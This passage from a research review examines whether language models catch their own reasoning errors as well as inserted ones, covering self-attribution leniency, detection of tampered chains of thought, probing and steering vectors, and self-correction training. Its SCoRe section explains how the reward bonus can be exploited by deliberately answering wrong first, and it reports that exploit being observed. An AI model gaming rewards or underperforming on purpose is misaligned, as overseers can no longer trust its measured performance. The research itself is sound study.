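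Tsui reasonably describes 4.3–10.8% as a lower bound on the share of errors that the models had the knowledge to catch, since they may have had it for some of the others too. But the figure isn't a lower bound on the effect of the label. He chose solutions that the models had already got wrong, so the comparison rate for errors in the model's own turn is 0% by construction. On any second attempt, the models would probably get a few right whichever label was used. Isolating the label's effect would require also giving them a second attempt with the errors labelled as their own.

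*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of who appears to have written something from the effect of who actually wrote it. In one test, GPT-5 wrote fixes for software bugs, and then GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4 rated how likely each fix was to be correct. The projects' own tests showed which fixes worked. The score below is the probability that a working fix gets a higher rating than a broken one, so guessing would give 0.5.

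| Rater | Where the fix appears | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | User's message, in a new conversation | 0.99 |
| GPT-5 | Its own previous turn | 0.92 |
| GPT-5 | The same turn as the rating | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Its own previous turn | 0.99 |

GPT-5 could tell its broken fixes from its working ones when they arrived in a user's message, so it had the knowledge. Claude judged GPT-5's fixes just as well when they appeared under Claude's label. The loss appeared when the label and the true author were both the rater, and it came mostly from higher ratings for broken fixes. (A score of 0.99 is surprisingly high for judging code without running it, so the fixes may have been unusually easy to tell apart.)

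The same pattern held for other pairs of models, although in a set of computer-use scenarios the label alone also shifted the ratings. Explicitly telling a model that it had written the code typically changed its rating by less than half a point on a ten-point scale, so being told who the author is does not by itself explain the leniency.

Labeling an error as the model's own was enough to stop most corrections in Tsui's models. The same label usually had little effect on Khullar and colleagues' raters unless the rater had also written the text. This may be because a request for a rating already prompts the model to check the text, which leaves the label less influence. If so, the remaining leniency towards a model's own text would come from how the model judges it, and experiments that only insert text would tend to miss that leniency.

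If the surrounding conversation makes a model lenient, reviewing the work in a new conversation should help. Song (2026) tested this in *Cross-Context Review*, using Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. Song varied how much of the original conversation the model could see during the review. The score, F1, combines the share of reported problems that were real with the share of planted errors that the review found.

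| Review | F1 |
|---|---|
| New session, finished work only | 28.6% |
| Original session, one review | 27.1% |
| New session, with the original request | 23.8% |
| Original session, second review | 21.7% |

A review in a new session beat a second review in the original session (p = 0.004) but didn't clearly beat a single review there (p = 0.26). In the first version of the paper, Song claimed a clear advantage over both. In the updated version, Song dropped one of the three single-review runs because most of that run's findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the results files. With that run included, the advantage over a single review would be significant.

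Even the remaining advantage is uncertain. Reviews in the original session were in Korean and those in the new session were in English, and this difference could have favored either condition. The errors were also planted, so the experiment doesn't show whether a new session helps a model find errors it made itself. The medical-image study by Jin and colleagues suggests it may not, since the models they tested were lenient with their own wrong answers even in a fresh context.

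### Can models tell that text isn't theirs?

So far, a label has identified whose text the model was reading. An error inserted into a model's chain of thought is labelled as the model's own, but the model might still detect that it didn't write it. If so, resisting inserted errors could depend on detecting the tampering, which wouldn't help the model catch its own errors.

Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, tested four large open-weight reasoning models, including GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek V3.2. They altered half of the chains of thought and warned the models that this might have happened. The models' accuracy at telling altered chains from untouched ones was usually only modestly above chance (50%), and the difference was often not significant. This held even for drastic changes, such as deleting the second half of the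 chain or replacing all of it with another model's. When the models were not warned, their accuracy was at chance.

The models were no better at detecting changes to their own chains of reasoning than to those of other models. If they knew their own style of reasoning well, they should have done better on their own chains. When Napa and colleagues told them that one step had changed and asked which, the models almost never found a deleted or paraphrased step. They found an inserted irrelevant step between 42.5% and 89.5% of the time, presumably because it stood out as off topic. None of the changes was designed to be a mathematical error, so the experiment measures how well models notice editing, not how well they catch mistakes.

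Some commercial models are better at recognizing text they didn't write. Wang and colleagues asked models simple questions of taste, such as whether they prefer indie games or blockbusters, and kept the questions that a model always answered the same way. They then inserted text arguing for the opposite choice into the model's reasoning, its answer or an earlier turn. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 denied writing the inserted text in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on where the text was, and never denied writing its own text. With more explicit prompts, it detected up to 95% of the changes to its reasoning.

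Recognising the inserted text and resisting it were largely separate. Across models and conditions, the correlation between detection accuracy and the rate of returning to the original preference was 0.08. When the inserted text was the start of its answer, Claude Opus 4.5 disowned it but still went along with it in 28% of cases. When the text was in an earlier turn, the model's most common form of resistance was to return to its usual preference while still claiming the inserted text as its own, which it did in 28% of cases.

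Detection and resistance also depended on different features of the text. Having another model reword the inserted reasoning made Anthropic's models much more likely to detect it but had little consistent effect on whether they resisted it. Whether the text contradicted the model's preference had a large effect on resistance in every model. Returning to a preferred answer is easier than finding a false step in mathematics, so this result may not carry over to reasoning. If it does, resistance depends mostly on what the text claims.

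Models also seldom mention tampering unless someone asks. When Wang and colleagues replaced earlier turns in ordinary conversations and asked 14 models to continue, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 mentioned the replacement without being asked, and they did so rarely.

*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) used a change that is much harder to overlook. While 19 open-weight models answered simple factual questions, a program replaced every "the" they wrote with an odd word such as "canoe". Depending on the model, between 1% and 46% of replies remarked that a word was out of place. Fewer than 0.1% said that a word had been substituted. The other replies that remarked on the word gave innocent explanations, such as a typo, a joke or a mistake in the user's question. One model, asked for the capital of Australia, wrote "Canoeberra is canoeberra. Wait, I mean" and then gave the right name.

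Cetoli also measured surprisal, which is −ln p for a token to which the model gave probability p. For all 19 models, surprisal was higher in the eight tokens after a substitution than in an undisturbed answer. He takes this as a sign that the models registered the change internally. That reading goes further than the evidence, since an odd word makes the next words harder to predict no matter who wrote it. The test also makes tampering difficult to report, because the program kept replacing "the" in any sentence the model wrote about the problem. Still, the models had plenty of chances to report interference, and they almost always attributed the problem to themselves or the user.

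These experiments make it unlikely that models resist inserted errors because they detect the insertion. The open-weight models in most recovery experiments can barely detect edits even when warned, and in these experiments they get no warning. When they recover, they must be reacting to the content of the step or solving the problem again regardless of it. Both could also work on a model's own errors, so in this respect the two abilities look more alike than the difference in authorship suggests.

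A model might still catch an inserted error more easily than its own, even without recognising the step as foreign, if the unfamiliar style prompts it to re-check. To measure this effect, researchers could write the same false step in the model's own style and in another style, insert each version in a separate trial, and compare how often the model recovers.

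## What happens inside the model when it notices an error

If a model reacts to the content of a faulty step regardless of who wrote it, the same internal process might handle both inserted errors and the model's own. Test scores alone can't confirm this, so some researchers have looked inside the network for a signal that marks an error and tried to strengthen it to see whether the model corrects more errors.

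### Reading and changing activations

A linear probe is a simple formula that reads a property off h, the list of a token's activations at one layer. To train one, a researcher collects activations from many right and wrong solutions, then fits a list of weights w and a constant b so that

p(wrong | h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

is high for the wrong solutions and low for the right ones. Researchers usually report a probe's AUROC, the probability that it gives a random wrong solution a higher score than a random right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

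A difference-of-means vector, such as the direction Tsui used for steering, needs no fitting. If activations had only two numbers and averaged (2, 1) in correct solutions and (3, 4) in wrong ones, the vector would be (1, 3).

A probe can pick up information that the model never uses. It can also predict errors without detecting them, for instance by tracking how hard the question is. Steering is better evidence of causation, but one vector can change several things in the model's behaviour at once.

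### Wrong reasoning, right answer

*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used both methods on four open-weight reasoning models: Qwen3-4B and three models distilled from R1, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. GPT-5 wrote the opening of a solution to each GSM8K question and stopped right after a wrong calculation. The tested model continued from there, finished its thinking and wrote a final answer. A small checking model then graded both the conclusion of the thinking and the final answer.

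In one question, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four, and sells the rest for $2 each. The inserted opening contained the error 3 + 4 = 6. R1-32B then calculated that 10 eggs were left over and that Janet makes $20. In its final answer, it reworked the problem with 3 + 4 = 7 and got the correct $18, without mentioning the change.

This happened on 55% to 77% of the GSM8K questions for the three R1 models. They corrected the error during their thinking less than 6% of the time. Qwen3-4B corrected it during its thinking 43% of the time and only in the answer another 20% of the time.

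Phan and colleagues call the second pattern hidden self-correction. To test whether the model was just solving the problem again when it wrote the answer, without noticing the error, they hid the question and left it only the faulty reasoning. The rate of hidden self-correction fell from 74% to 67% for R1-32B and from 55% to 41% for R1-8B, but most of the effect remained.

That doesn't rule out the model solving the problem again, because the faulty reasoning about the ducks still contains the 16, the 3, the 4 and the $2. A model that redoes 3 + 4 will get 7 whether or not it noticed the 6. When the thinking ended right after the inserted error and the models went straight to their answers, they recovered 67% to 81% of the time on GSM8K, as one would expect if they were solving the problem afresh. Memorised answers are a less likely explanation, because the models still recovered 49% to 72%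 of the time when GPT-5 rewrote the questions with new numbers and names.

### The missing denominator

On unaltered questions, the models almost never reached a right answer after wrong thinking. The highest rate was 1.9% of all questions, for R1-8B on GSM8K. Phan and colleagues conclude that models don't use this ability unless someone inserts an error. But on most of the questions the thinking was right, so there was nothing to correct. The comparison should use only the cases where the thinking was wrong.

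R1-8B's thinking was wrong on 17.5% of the questions. It answered 15.6% of all questions wrongly after wrong thinking and 1.9% correctly, so it recovered in about 11% (1.9 / 17.5) of the cases where its thinking was wrong. The table gives the same calculation for all four models, in percent.

| Model | Thinking and answer wrong | Thinking wrong, answer right | Recovery from own wrong thinking | Recovery after an inserted error |
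|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-8B | 15.6 | 1.9 | 10.9 | 55–59 |
| R1-14B | 6.8 | 0.5 | 6.8 | 77–82 |
| R1-32B | 5.0 | 0.5 | 9.1 | 74–79 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3.9 | 0.2 | 4.9 | about 35 |

The last column also counts only runs in which the thinking stayed wrong. It gives ranges for the R1 models because their rate of correction during thinking is known only to be below 6%.

R1-8B now appears to recover from inserted errors about 5 times as often as from its own, instead of 29 times. For the other models, the ratio is between 7 and 12. The recovery rates for the models' own errors are rough, since 0.5% of GSM8K's 1,319 test questions is only about seven. On the harder MATH-500 problems, two models never recovered and the other two recovered in 8% to 9% of cases, or one or two problems each.

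A gap of 30 to 75 percentage points remains, but the selection effects described earlier apply here too. The calculation leaves out any slip the model fixed while thinking. The model's remaining errors come from questions it finds hard, whereas GPT-5 inserted an error into every question.

Selection by question could explain the whole gap. Suppose R1-8B recovers from 10.9% of errors on the 17.5% of questions it gets wrong by itself, whoever made the error. To recover from 55.1% of inserted errors overall, it would need a rate of 64.5% on the remaining questions, since

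0.175 × 10.9 + 0.825 × 64.5 ≈ 55.1

A model could plausibly redo an easy sum correctly 64.5% of the time. The same calculation requires rates of 83% for R1-14B and 78% for R1-32B. So the unexplained part could be anything from zero to most of the gap, and these totals can't narrow it down. A better comparison would check how often each model recovered from an inserted error on the questions it got wrong on its own.

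### The critique vector

To find out what the recoveries have in common, Phan and colleagues paired two runs on each question from GSM8K's training set. In one, nobody inserted an error, and both the thinking and the answer were right. In the other, an inserted error made the thinking wrong, but the answer was still right. They averaged the activations over the tokens of each answer and took the difference of means over N questions:

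v = (1/N) · Σ_q (h_inserted(q) − h_unaltered(q))

They call v the critique vector. It separates answers that follow wrong thinking from answers that follow right thinking, whereas Tsui's direction separates the model's turn from the user's.

Both answers are right, so v can't simply represent a correct answer. But the two runs also differ in whether the answer contradicts or repeats the thinking before it, and in whether the context contains false arithmetic.

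Phan and colleagues checked whether the signal reflects only false arithmetic. They had trained a probe to separate the two kinds of run, and they applied it to runs where the model never recovered from the inserted error. It labelled 64% to 68% of these failures as recoveries, compared with at least 98.6% of real recoveries. They regard the first figure as close to chance and take this as a sign that the probe responds to recovery. But a probe that responded only to recovery should have labelled almost none of the failures as recoveries, so this one seems to respond to both recovery and false arithmetic.

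A new probe, trained to separate recoveries from failures after inserted errors, reached an AUROC between 0.89 and 0.99 on GSM8K. The presence of false arithmetic can't explain this result, since both groups contained it. Contradiction between the answer and the thinking still could, because a recovered answer contradicts the thinking and a failed one usually matches it.

Steering with the critique vector had its largest effects on inserted errors. The table shows accuracy before and after adding the vector at strength 1. ProcessBench contains solutions by other models. People have marked the first wrong step, and the tested model has to find it. AIME is a hard mathematics competition, and its column combines the 30 problems from 2024 with the 30 from 2025.

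| Model | GSM8K with inserted errors | ProcessBench | Unaltered GSM8K | AIME, problems solved of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 42.4 → 63.7 | 78.7 → 81.2 | 57.7 → 62.9 | 31 → 33 |
| R1-8B | 57.0 → 73.5 | 40.5 → 43.0 | 70.7 → 70.7 | 24 → 24 |
| R1-14B | 81.0 → 85.6 | 72.1 → 73.8 | 71.3 → 70.3 | 31 → 32 |
| R1-32B | 79.4 → 86.3 | 75.7 → 77.9 | 89.2 → 89.6 | 35 → 36 |

The results in the first column are somewhat inflated, because Phan and colleagues used those training questions to choose the layer where steering made the most difference. The effect also holds on test questions, where adding the vector raised Qwen3-4B's score from 77% to nearly 90% and subtracting it lowered the score to just above 50%.

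The ProcessBench result is the best evidence that the two abilities share something. The vector comes entirely from inserted errors, yet it helped all four models find errors that other models had made in honest attempts at a problem. It also produced modest gains of 1 to 7 points on BIG-Bench Mistake, which contains PaLM 2's own errors, but these still weren't the tested model's own.

Adding the vector had mixed effects on unaltered benchmarks, where the only errors to fix are the model's own, although Phan and colleagues report consistent gains. Across four models and four benchmarks, it raised accuracy in seven cases, left it unchanged in seven and lowered it in two. On AIME, the four models together solved 125 of 240 problems with the vector added and 121 without it. Subtracting the vector had a more consistent effect, lowering accuracy in 13 of the 16 cases.

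A model that already gets most questions right has little room to improve, so it's fairer to compare the share of failures that steering removed. Steering removed between 24% and 38% of failures after inserted errors, at most 12% on unaltered GSM8K, and about 3% on AIME. Phan and colleagues suggest that failures on AIME come from missing knowledge, which rechecking can't supply. That explanation is plausible, and if it's right, it remains open whether the model checks its own work and inserted work in the same way.

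The unaltered GSM8K scores are also inconsistent between experiments. Without steering, Qwen3-4B scored 57.7% here and about 96% in the experiment that compared thinking with answers. Even if the experiments sampled the models' replies differently, that seems unlikely to explain a 38-point gap on grade-school problems. If something else caused many of the failures, such as a length limit, Qwen3-4B's 5-point gain may have little to do with catching errors.

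### Detecting an error, or being ready to revise

The critique vector might help because it makes the model better at telling right steps from wrong ones. Or it might only make the model more willing to recheck its work, which is bound to help when someone has planted an error there.

The words associated with the vector fit the second reading. A technique called the logit lens multiplies a vector by the model's output weights to see which tokens it makes more likely. For R1-32B, the top tokens included "Wait", "however" and the Chinese for "but actually". For Qwen3-4B, they included "wrongly", "Nope" and "Actually". These are the words that come before a change of mind, whether or not the change is justified. (They also come from vectors at later layers than the ones used for steering.)

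On the other hand, a model that simply reported errors more often would also flag more correct solutions as wrong. ProcessBench includes correct solutions, and overall accuracy rose for every model. Qwen3-4B did raise more false alarms, but its gains on incorrect solutions outweighed them. So the vector probably makes the models slightly better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, unless they reported too few errors to begin with, in which case reporting more would be enough to raise the overall score.

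Phan and colleagues compared their vector only with the model's representation of the word "wrong", which had small and inconsistent effects. A vector for general hesitation would be a useful further control.

In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) found a vector of roughly that kind. They studied three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models on unaltered problems. Whenever a model proposed an answer during its thinking, they appended "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is" and recorded the number it would give. They then took the difference of means between high and low confidence as a confidence vector.

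Adding this vector made the models less likely to follow a proposed answer with a word like "Wait", and subtracting it made them more likely to. When it was added from the middle of a solution onwards, the models on average proposed about four fewer answers after that point and wrote 1,300 fewer tokens. When it was subtracted, they proposed nearly five more answers and wrote up to 2,500 more tokens. Accuracy hardly changed either way.

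The models had little to gain from these extra checks, because in about 87% of solutions they proposed a single answer and repeated it several times. Still, the experiment shows that a vector can increase re-checking without making the model noticeably better at catching its own errors. The critique vector could work the same way and still score well on inserted errors, where Tsui found that the word "Wait" alone repairs most failures. Steering with the confidence vector after an inserted error would show how much of the critique vector's effect comes from extra re-checking.

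### Signals that predict a model's own errors

Several other groups studied errors that models made themselves. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, gave Gemma 2 2B sums such as 327 + 471 and read its activations at the equals sign, just before it wrote the result. Their probes recovered both the first digit the model was about to write and the first digit of the correct sum, each with over 90% accuracy, even when the two differed. Another probe predicted whether the model would get that digit right, also with over 90% accuracy.

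This signal carried over from bare sums to word problems. Without retraining, the probes detected errors in the steps of GSM8K solutions with about 85% accuracy. But pointing the errors out to the model didn't help much. Sun and colleagues took 178 steps that the probe had flagged and that were actually wrong, and asked the model to redo each one, with messages such as "That step looks suspicious." With the best message, the model fixed 21 of them (11.8%).

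The probe reads the activations before the digit exists, so it would give the same score if a researcher, rather than the model, then supplied the digit. It can therefore predict the model's own errors but can't detect inserted ones. One could check for both by comparing the digit in the text with the correct digit that the other probe recovers. Sun and colleagues didn't test inserted errors, so it is unknown whether the model itself makes this comparison.

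In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a whole solution would end in a wrong answer. On new problems, the AUROC ranged from 0.72 to 0.96 across five models. When asked directly, Qwen2.5-3B rated its confidence in its wrong solutions at 4.55 out of 5, almost as high as in its correct ones (4.87).

Yuan and colleagues conclude that models detect their errors but conceal them. The timing makes that doubtful. For Qwen2.5-3B, the AUROC was already 0.79 after the first step. Yuan and colleagues note that no error had appeared in the text by then, so the signal at that point can't be a response to one. It may instead reflect how hard the problem is or how promising the chosen approach is. Difficulty can't fully explain the signal, because wrong attempts scored higher than right attempts at the same problem, but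 that comparison used only 13 to 24 problems per model, and the difference was small for one model.

The signal also did little to help the model correct its errors. Steering against the probe's direction raised accuracy by at most 4 points, and at high strength it lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 6. Asking the model to try again whenever its answer didn't match the answer key raised accuracy by 1 point. Copying activations from a correct solution into a new attempt could reduce accuracy to zero. Yuan and colleagues see that last result as the strongest evidence that the signal doesn't cause anything, but activations from a different text might disrupt any model, whatever they represent.

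The critique vector did improve recovery, but most of the apparent conflict with this result disappears when models' own errors and inserted errors are considered separately. Phan and colleagues got their large gains on inserted errors. On the models' own errors, their vector changed GSM8K accuracy by between −1 and +5 points, much like the small effects that Yuan and colleagues found on mathematics problems. Neither group built a vector from models' own errors and tested it on inserted ones.

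*On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller experiment, which suggests that the weak effects don't come from choosing the wrong kind of vector. The experiment used a model with 3 million parameters, trained to play a game in which it combines six numbers to reach a target and can go back if it gets stuck. A program can compute exactly whether the target is still within reach, so mistakes can be identified with certainty. By the end of a solution, probes could predict success with an AUROC of about 0.94. But neither the probes' directions, nor differences of means, nor vectors optimised to produce right answers reliably improved the model's play.

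Locating an error is harder still. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026), the researchers had Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters attempt hard mathematics problems. They then continued each failed solution many times from different points to find the step after which almost no continuation reached the right answer. A probe of the models' hidden states distinguished right from wrong solutions with an AUROC of 0.81, but simple text features, such as length and frequency of backtracking, gave 0.77 to 0.78.

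Subhnil and colleagues trained a probe on thousands of examples to find the fatal step in the 4B model's solutions. It came within two steps of the right place 46.3% of the time, compared with 46.9% for a rule that always guessed the same fraction of the way through a solution. The labels are noisy because they came from only 4 to 16 continuations per point, so even a good probe might have scored badly. Averaging several probes did slightly better than the rule in one of two versions. So far there is little evidence that a model's activations indicate where its own reasoning went wrong.

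### The same check on own and foreign answers

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a direct comparison, though it used short factual answers and no chain of thought. Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 trivia questions. It then saw each answer again, judged whether it was correct, and gave a second answer. In a separate test, it judged wrong answers that it hadn't written.

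The model accepted 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. Kumaran and colleagues summarise this with a measure called sensitivity:

d′ = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted)

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal distribution. A model that accepts all answers equally often scores 0, so a general tendency to accept or reject answers doesn't raise d′. Gemma scored 1.67 on its own answers. On foreign wrong answers, it scored 2.57 when they were plausible and 5.08 when they had nothing to do with the question. It was less inclined to accept foreign answers in general.

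So the model is better at rejecting other people's errors, and not only because it trusts them less. A single checker could still explain this difference. The model's own wrong answers come from questions where its knowledge failed, while many of the other wrong answers were probably to questions it could answer.

The signal behind these judgments appears at the line break right after the answer, before the model has read the request to check it. A probe there predicted which of the model's own wrong answers it would later reject, with an AUROC of 0.96. The probability the model had given the answer predicted this no better than chance (0.48). A model can therefore reject an answer that it had just found likely enough to write. This must be possible if a single checker catches both the model's own errors and inserted ones.

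The signal also affects how well the model detects errors. When Kumaran and colleagues blanked out the answer, sensitivity fell from 1.17 to 0.09 on a smaller sample. Restoring only the activations at the line break, at one middle layer, recovered about 74% of the loss. Removing only those activations had no effect, apparently because the last token of the answer carries the same information.

It was much harder to predict whether the model could fix an error. When the model changed its own wrong answers, about a third of the changes were right, and the probe identified these with an AUROC of only 0.61. For foreign answers, the AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.86. A signal at the same place in the text therefore works for both kinds of answer, but training a probe on one kind and testing it on the other would better show whether the signal is the same.

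### Why one checker could miss a model's own errors

*The Validation Gap* shows how a check can work well on many inserted errors and fail on the kind models tend to make. Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) gave four small models (1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters) solved word problems that contained a one-digit addition, and asked whether the solution was valid. An error could be in the addition ("5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples") or in the conclusion ("5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 16 apples").

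Bertolazzi and colleagues traced the models' verdicts to a few attention heads, the parts of a network that let one token draw on earlier ones. Some of these heads, which they call consistency heads, responded strongly when the digits of the sum matched the digits of the conclusion. They compare the two numbers in the text without doing any addition.

A solution that repeats the same error ("5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples") therefore passes the check. Qwen2.5-1.5B could tell flawed from correct solutions about 60% of the time when the numbers didn't match, but only 12% when the error was consistent. Copying the activations of just six consistency heads from a run with mismatched numbers made the model reject many of the consistent errors.

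All four models added perfectly when asked for the result, but they computed the sum in the later layers, after the middle layers had compared the digits. When the researchers fed activations from layer 22 back into layer 1, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on consistent errors rose by about 81 points. Wu and colleagues similarly hypothesize that models solve and verify in separate, poorly connected circuits, but here the missing connection runs from the solver to the verifier.

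This experiment used only inserted errors, so it didn't test whether consistency heads respond to a model's own errors. Even if they do, they would often miss them, because a model that miscalculates a sum normally carries the wrong number into the next line, so the error tends to be consistent with the text that follows. The same heads would catch an inserted error more easily because it often clashes with the text around it.

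## Training on inserted mistakes and training on the model's own

If resisting inserted errors and catching one's own are the same skill, training a model on either kind of error should improve it on both. Developers could then use a program to insert mistakes and corrections into correct solutions, and the model could learn to correct itself by imitating the results.

### Imitating corrections

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) found that training by imitation didn't work well even when the mistakes were the model's own. They tested Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH, a set of competition math problems. The model answered a problem, read a message that its solution might contain an error, and answered again. Before it was trained to correct itself, its second answers were less accurate than its first.

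"Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning" first reports supervised fine-tuning on two kinds of examples: conversations in which Gemini had corrected a wrong answer, and wrong solutions paired with right solutions to the same problem. It also describes adding examples in which both attempts were right, to teach the model to leave right answers alone. The table gives percentages of all test problems, and its last row is SCoRe, the reinforcement learning method developed afterwards.

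| Training | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| Successful corrections | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| The same, plus right answers kept | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Wrong-right pairs | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| The same, plus right answers kept | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

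Imitation could stop the model from changing right answers to wrong ones, but it hardly increased the number of wrong answers the model fixed. Kumar and colleagues found that the fine-tuned models often repeated their first attempt with few or no edits, which they call "behaviour collapse".

They found a second problem, distribution shift. While training the model on the wrong-right pairs, they tested how well it corrected a fixed set of first attempts by the original model and first attempts it wrote itself. Its correction rate rose on the fixed attempts but fell on the ones it wrote itself. Its first-attempt accuracy on the test problems was almost the same before training (52.6%) as after (52.4%), which suggests that the rate didn't fall because the model had stopped making easy errors. Training on errors from an earlier version of the same model apparently did not prepare it well to correct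 its current ones.

### Rewarding improvement

SCoRe uses reinforcement learning to train the model on its own attempts, which removes the distribution shift but not the collapse. When Kumar and colleagues rewarded only a correct second attempt, both attempts improved by the same amount. A model can earn the full reward by answering correctly the first time and repeating the answer.

They therefore split the training into two stages. Let r₁ and r₂ be 1 if the first and second attempts are right, and 0 otherwise. The first stage maximises

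E[r₂ − β · KL(first attempts, original model's first attempts)]

where KL measures how far the model's first attempts have drifted from those of the original model, and β sets the penalty for drifting. This keeps the original errors in the first attempts, so the model has to earn its reward by improving the second.

The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus of α(r₂ − r₁) for improvement. The table below shows the total reward, leaving out a small penalty for drift. The last column uses α = 10, the value *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (Abbasloo and Cheng, 2026) used when implementing SCoRe on other models.

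| First attempt | Second attempt | Total reward | With α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | 1 + α | 11 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 − α | −9 |

On these totals, a model would do best by getting the first attempt wrong on purpose and then fixing it. Abbasloo and Cheng report seeing this exploit while developing a related method. Kumar and colleagues don't seem to have had this problem on MATH, where first-attempt accuracy rose to 60.0%.

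Their headline result on MATH is a gain of 15.6 percentage points in self-correction. Before training, the second attempt lowered accuracy by 11.2 points, and afterwards it raised accuracy by 4.4. But 14.4 points of the gain came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, and only 1.2 from fixing more wrong answers. Without the first stage of the method, the improvement between attempts fell from 4.4 to 2.2 points, and without the bonus it fell to 2.6.

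The programming results are more direct evidence on whether the two skills are the same. Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks. They then had it repair faulty MBPP programs written by another model, PaLM 2, and revise its own programs on a different test, HumanEval. The last column below converts their percentages to counts out of HumanEval's 164 problems.

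| Training | PaLM 2's faulty programs repaired | Own faulty programs repaired |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.3% | 13 of 76 (17%) |
| Wrong-right pairs | 59.8% | 7 of 72 (10%) |
| SCoRe | 60.6% | 25 of 78 (32%) |

Imitating the pairs made the model nearly as good as SCoRe at repairing PaLM 2's programs, but no better than before at repairing its own. So a model can improve at fixing another model's errors without improving at fixing its own. However, PaLM 2's programs came from the same collection as the training tasks, while the model's own programs were written for HumanEval, which was new to it. Imitation may just have transferred badly to new tasks.

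### Checking without being asked

In SCoRe, a message prompts the model to look again. In *S²R*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models to check and correct themselves within a single reply. For each problem, they sampled five solutions from the model they were about to train. They then built examples containing up to three of the model's own wrong attempts, each followed by a check that rejects it, and ending with a correct attempt. They excluded the wrong attempts from the loss, the quantity that training minimises, so the model read them but didn't learn to write them. After this fine-tuning, they used reinforcement learning to reward either the final answer alone or every attempt and check.

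The table shows the percentage of MATH-500 problems solved.

| Model | Before | After fine-tuning | After rewarding final answers | After rewarding every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0 | 49.6 | 55.0 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2 7B | 51.2 | 61.2 | 64.8 | 65.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 51.0 | 81.6 | 84.4 | 83.4 |

Self-correction probably explains little of Qwen2.5-Math's 31-point gain. The developer's instruction-tuned version already scored 83.2%, and fine-tuning on an equal number of another model's long chains of thought gave 80.2%. There is better evidence of self-correction after reinforcement learning, when Qwen2.5-Math corrected more of its wrong first answers and changed fewer right ones to wrong ones. The other training sets in the comparison contained solutions without mistakes or another model's reasoning, so the results don't show how much using the model's own errors helped.

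Ma and colleagues also compared two ways for Qwen2.5-Math to check its answers. The model rejected 57% of its wrong first answers when it checked by solving the problem again, and 68% when it had learned to check without doing so. With the second method it also approved fewer right answers, 83% instead of 91%, so part of the difference may just come from the model rejecting more answers overall.

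### A program that inserts mistakes

Wu and colleagues tested whether a model could learn self-correction from inserted mistakes alone, without reinforcement learning. They took the idea from self-driving cars. A system trained only on good driving drifted towards the edge of its lane. Its engineers fixed this by shifting the camera view during training and teaching the system to steer back.

For language models, Wu and colleagues replaced a correct step with three lines: a wrong step, the words "Ah! I made a mistake", and the correct step. In the multiplication 1234 × 5678, an example looks like this:

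| Line | Does the model learn to write it? |
|---|---|
| The four partial products, from 1234 × 8 = 9872 to 1234 × 5 = 6170 | Yes |
| 9872 + 86380 = 106252 | No, it is hidden from the loss |
| Ah! I made a mistake | Yes |
| 9872 + 86380 = 96252 | Yes |
| The remaining two additions | Yes |

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned three small models, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-1B, on four-digit multiplication and 4 × 4 Sudoku. In the training data, 80% of the solutions were entirely correct, and the other 20% contained one to four errors at random places. For comparison, they fine-tuned a second copy of each model on correct solutions only.

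The training hardly improved accuracy on multiplication, where every model gained less than 5 points. On Sudoku, Qwen2.5 and Llama gained about 10 points and gemma-3 gained nothing.

The models did learn to notice inserted errors, but they were much worse at noticing errors that their siblings had made.

| Model and task | Inserted errors noticed | Sibling's errors noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |
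| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| gemma-3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |

Qwen2.5 detected most of its sibling model's multiplication errors but repaired only 40% of them, compared with 99% of the inserted errors.

### Noticing a mistake and writing it again

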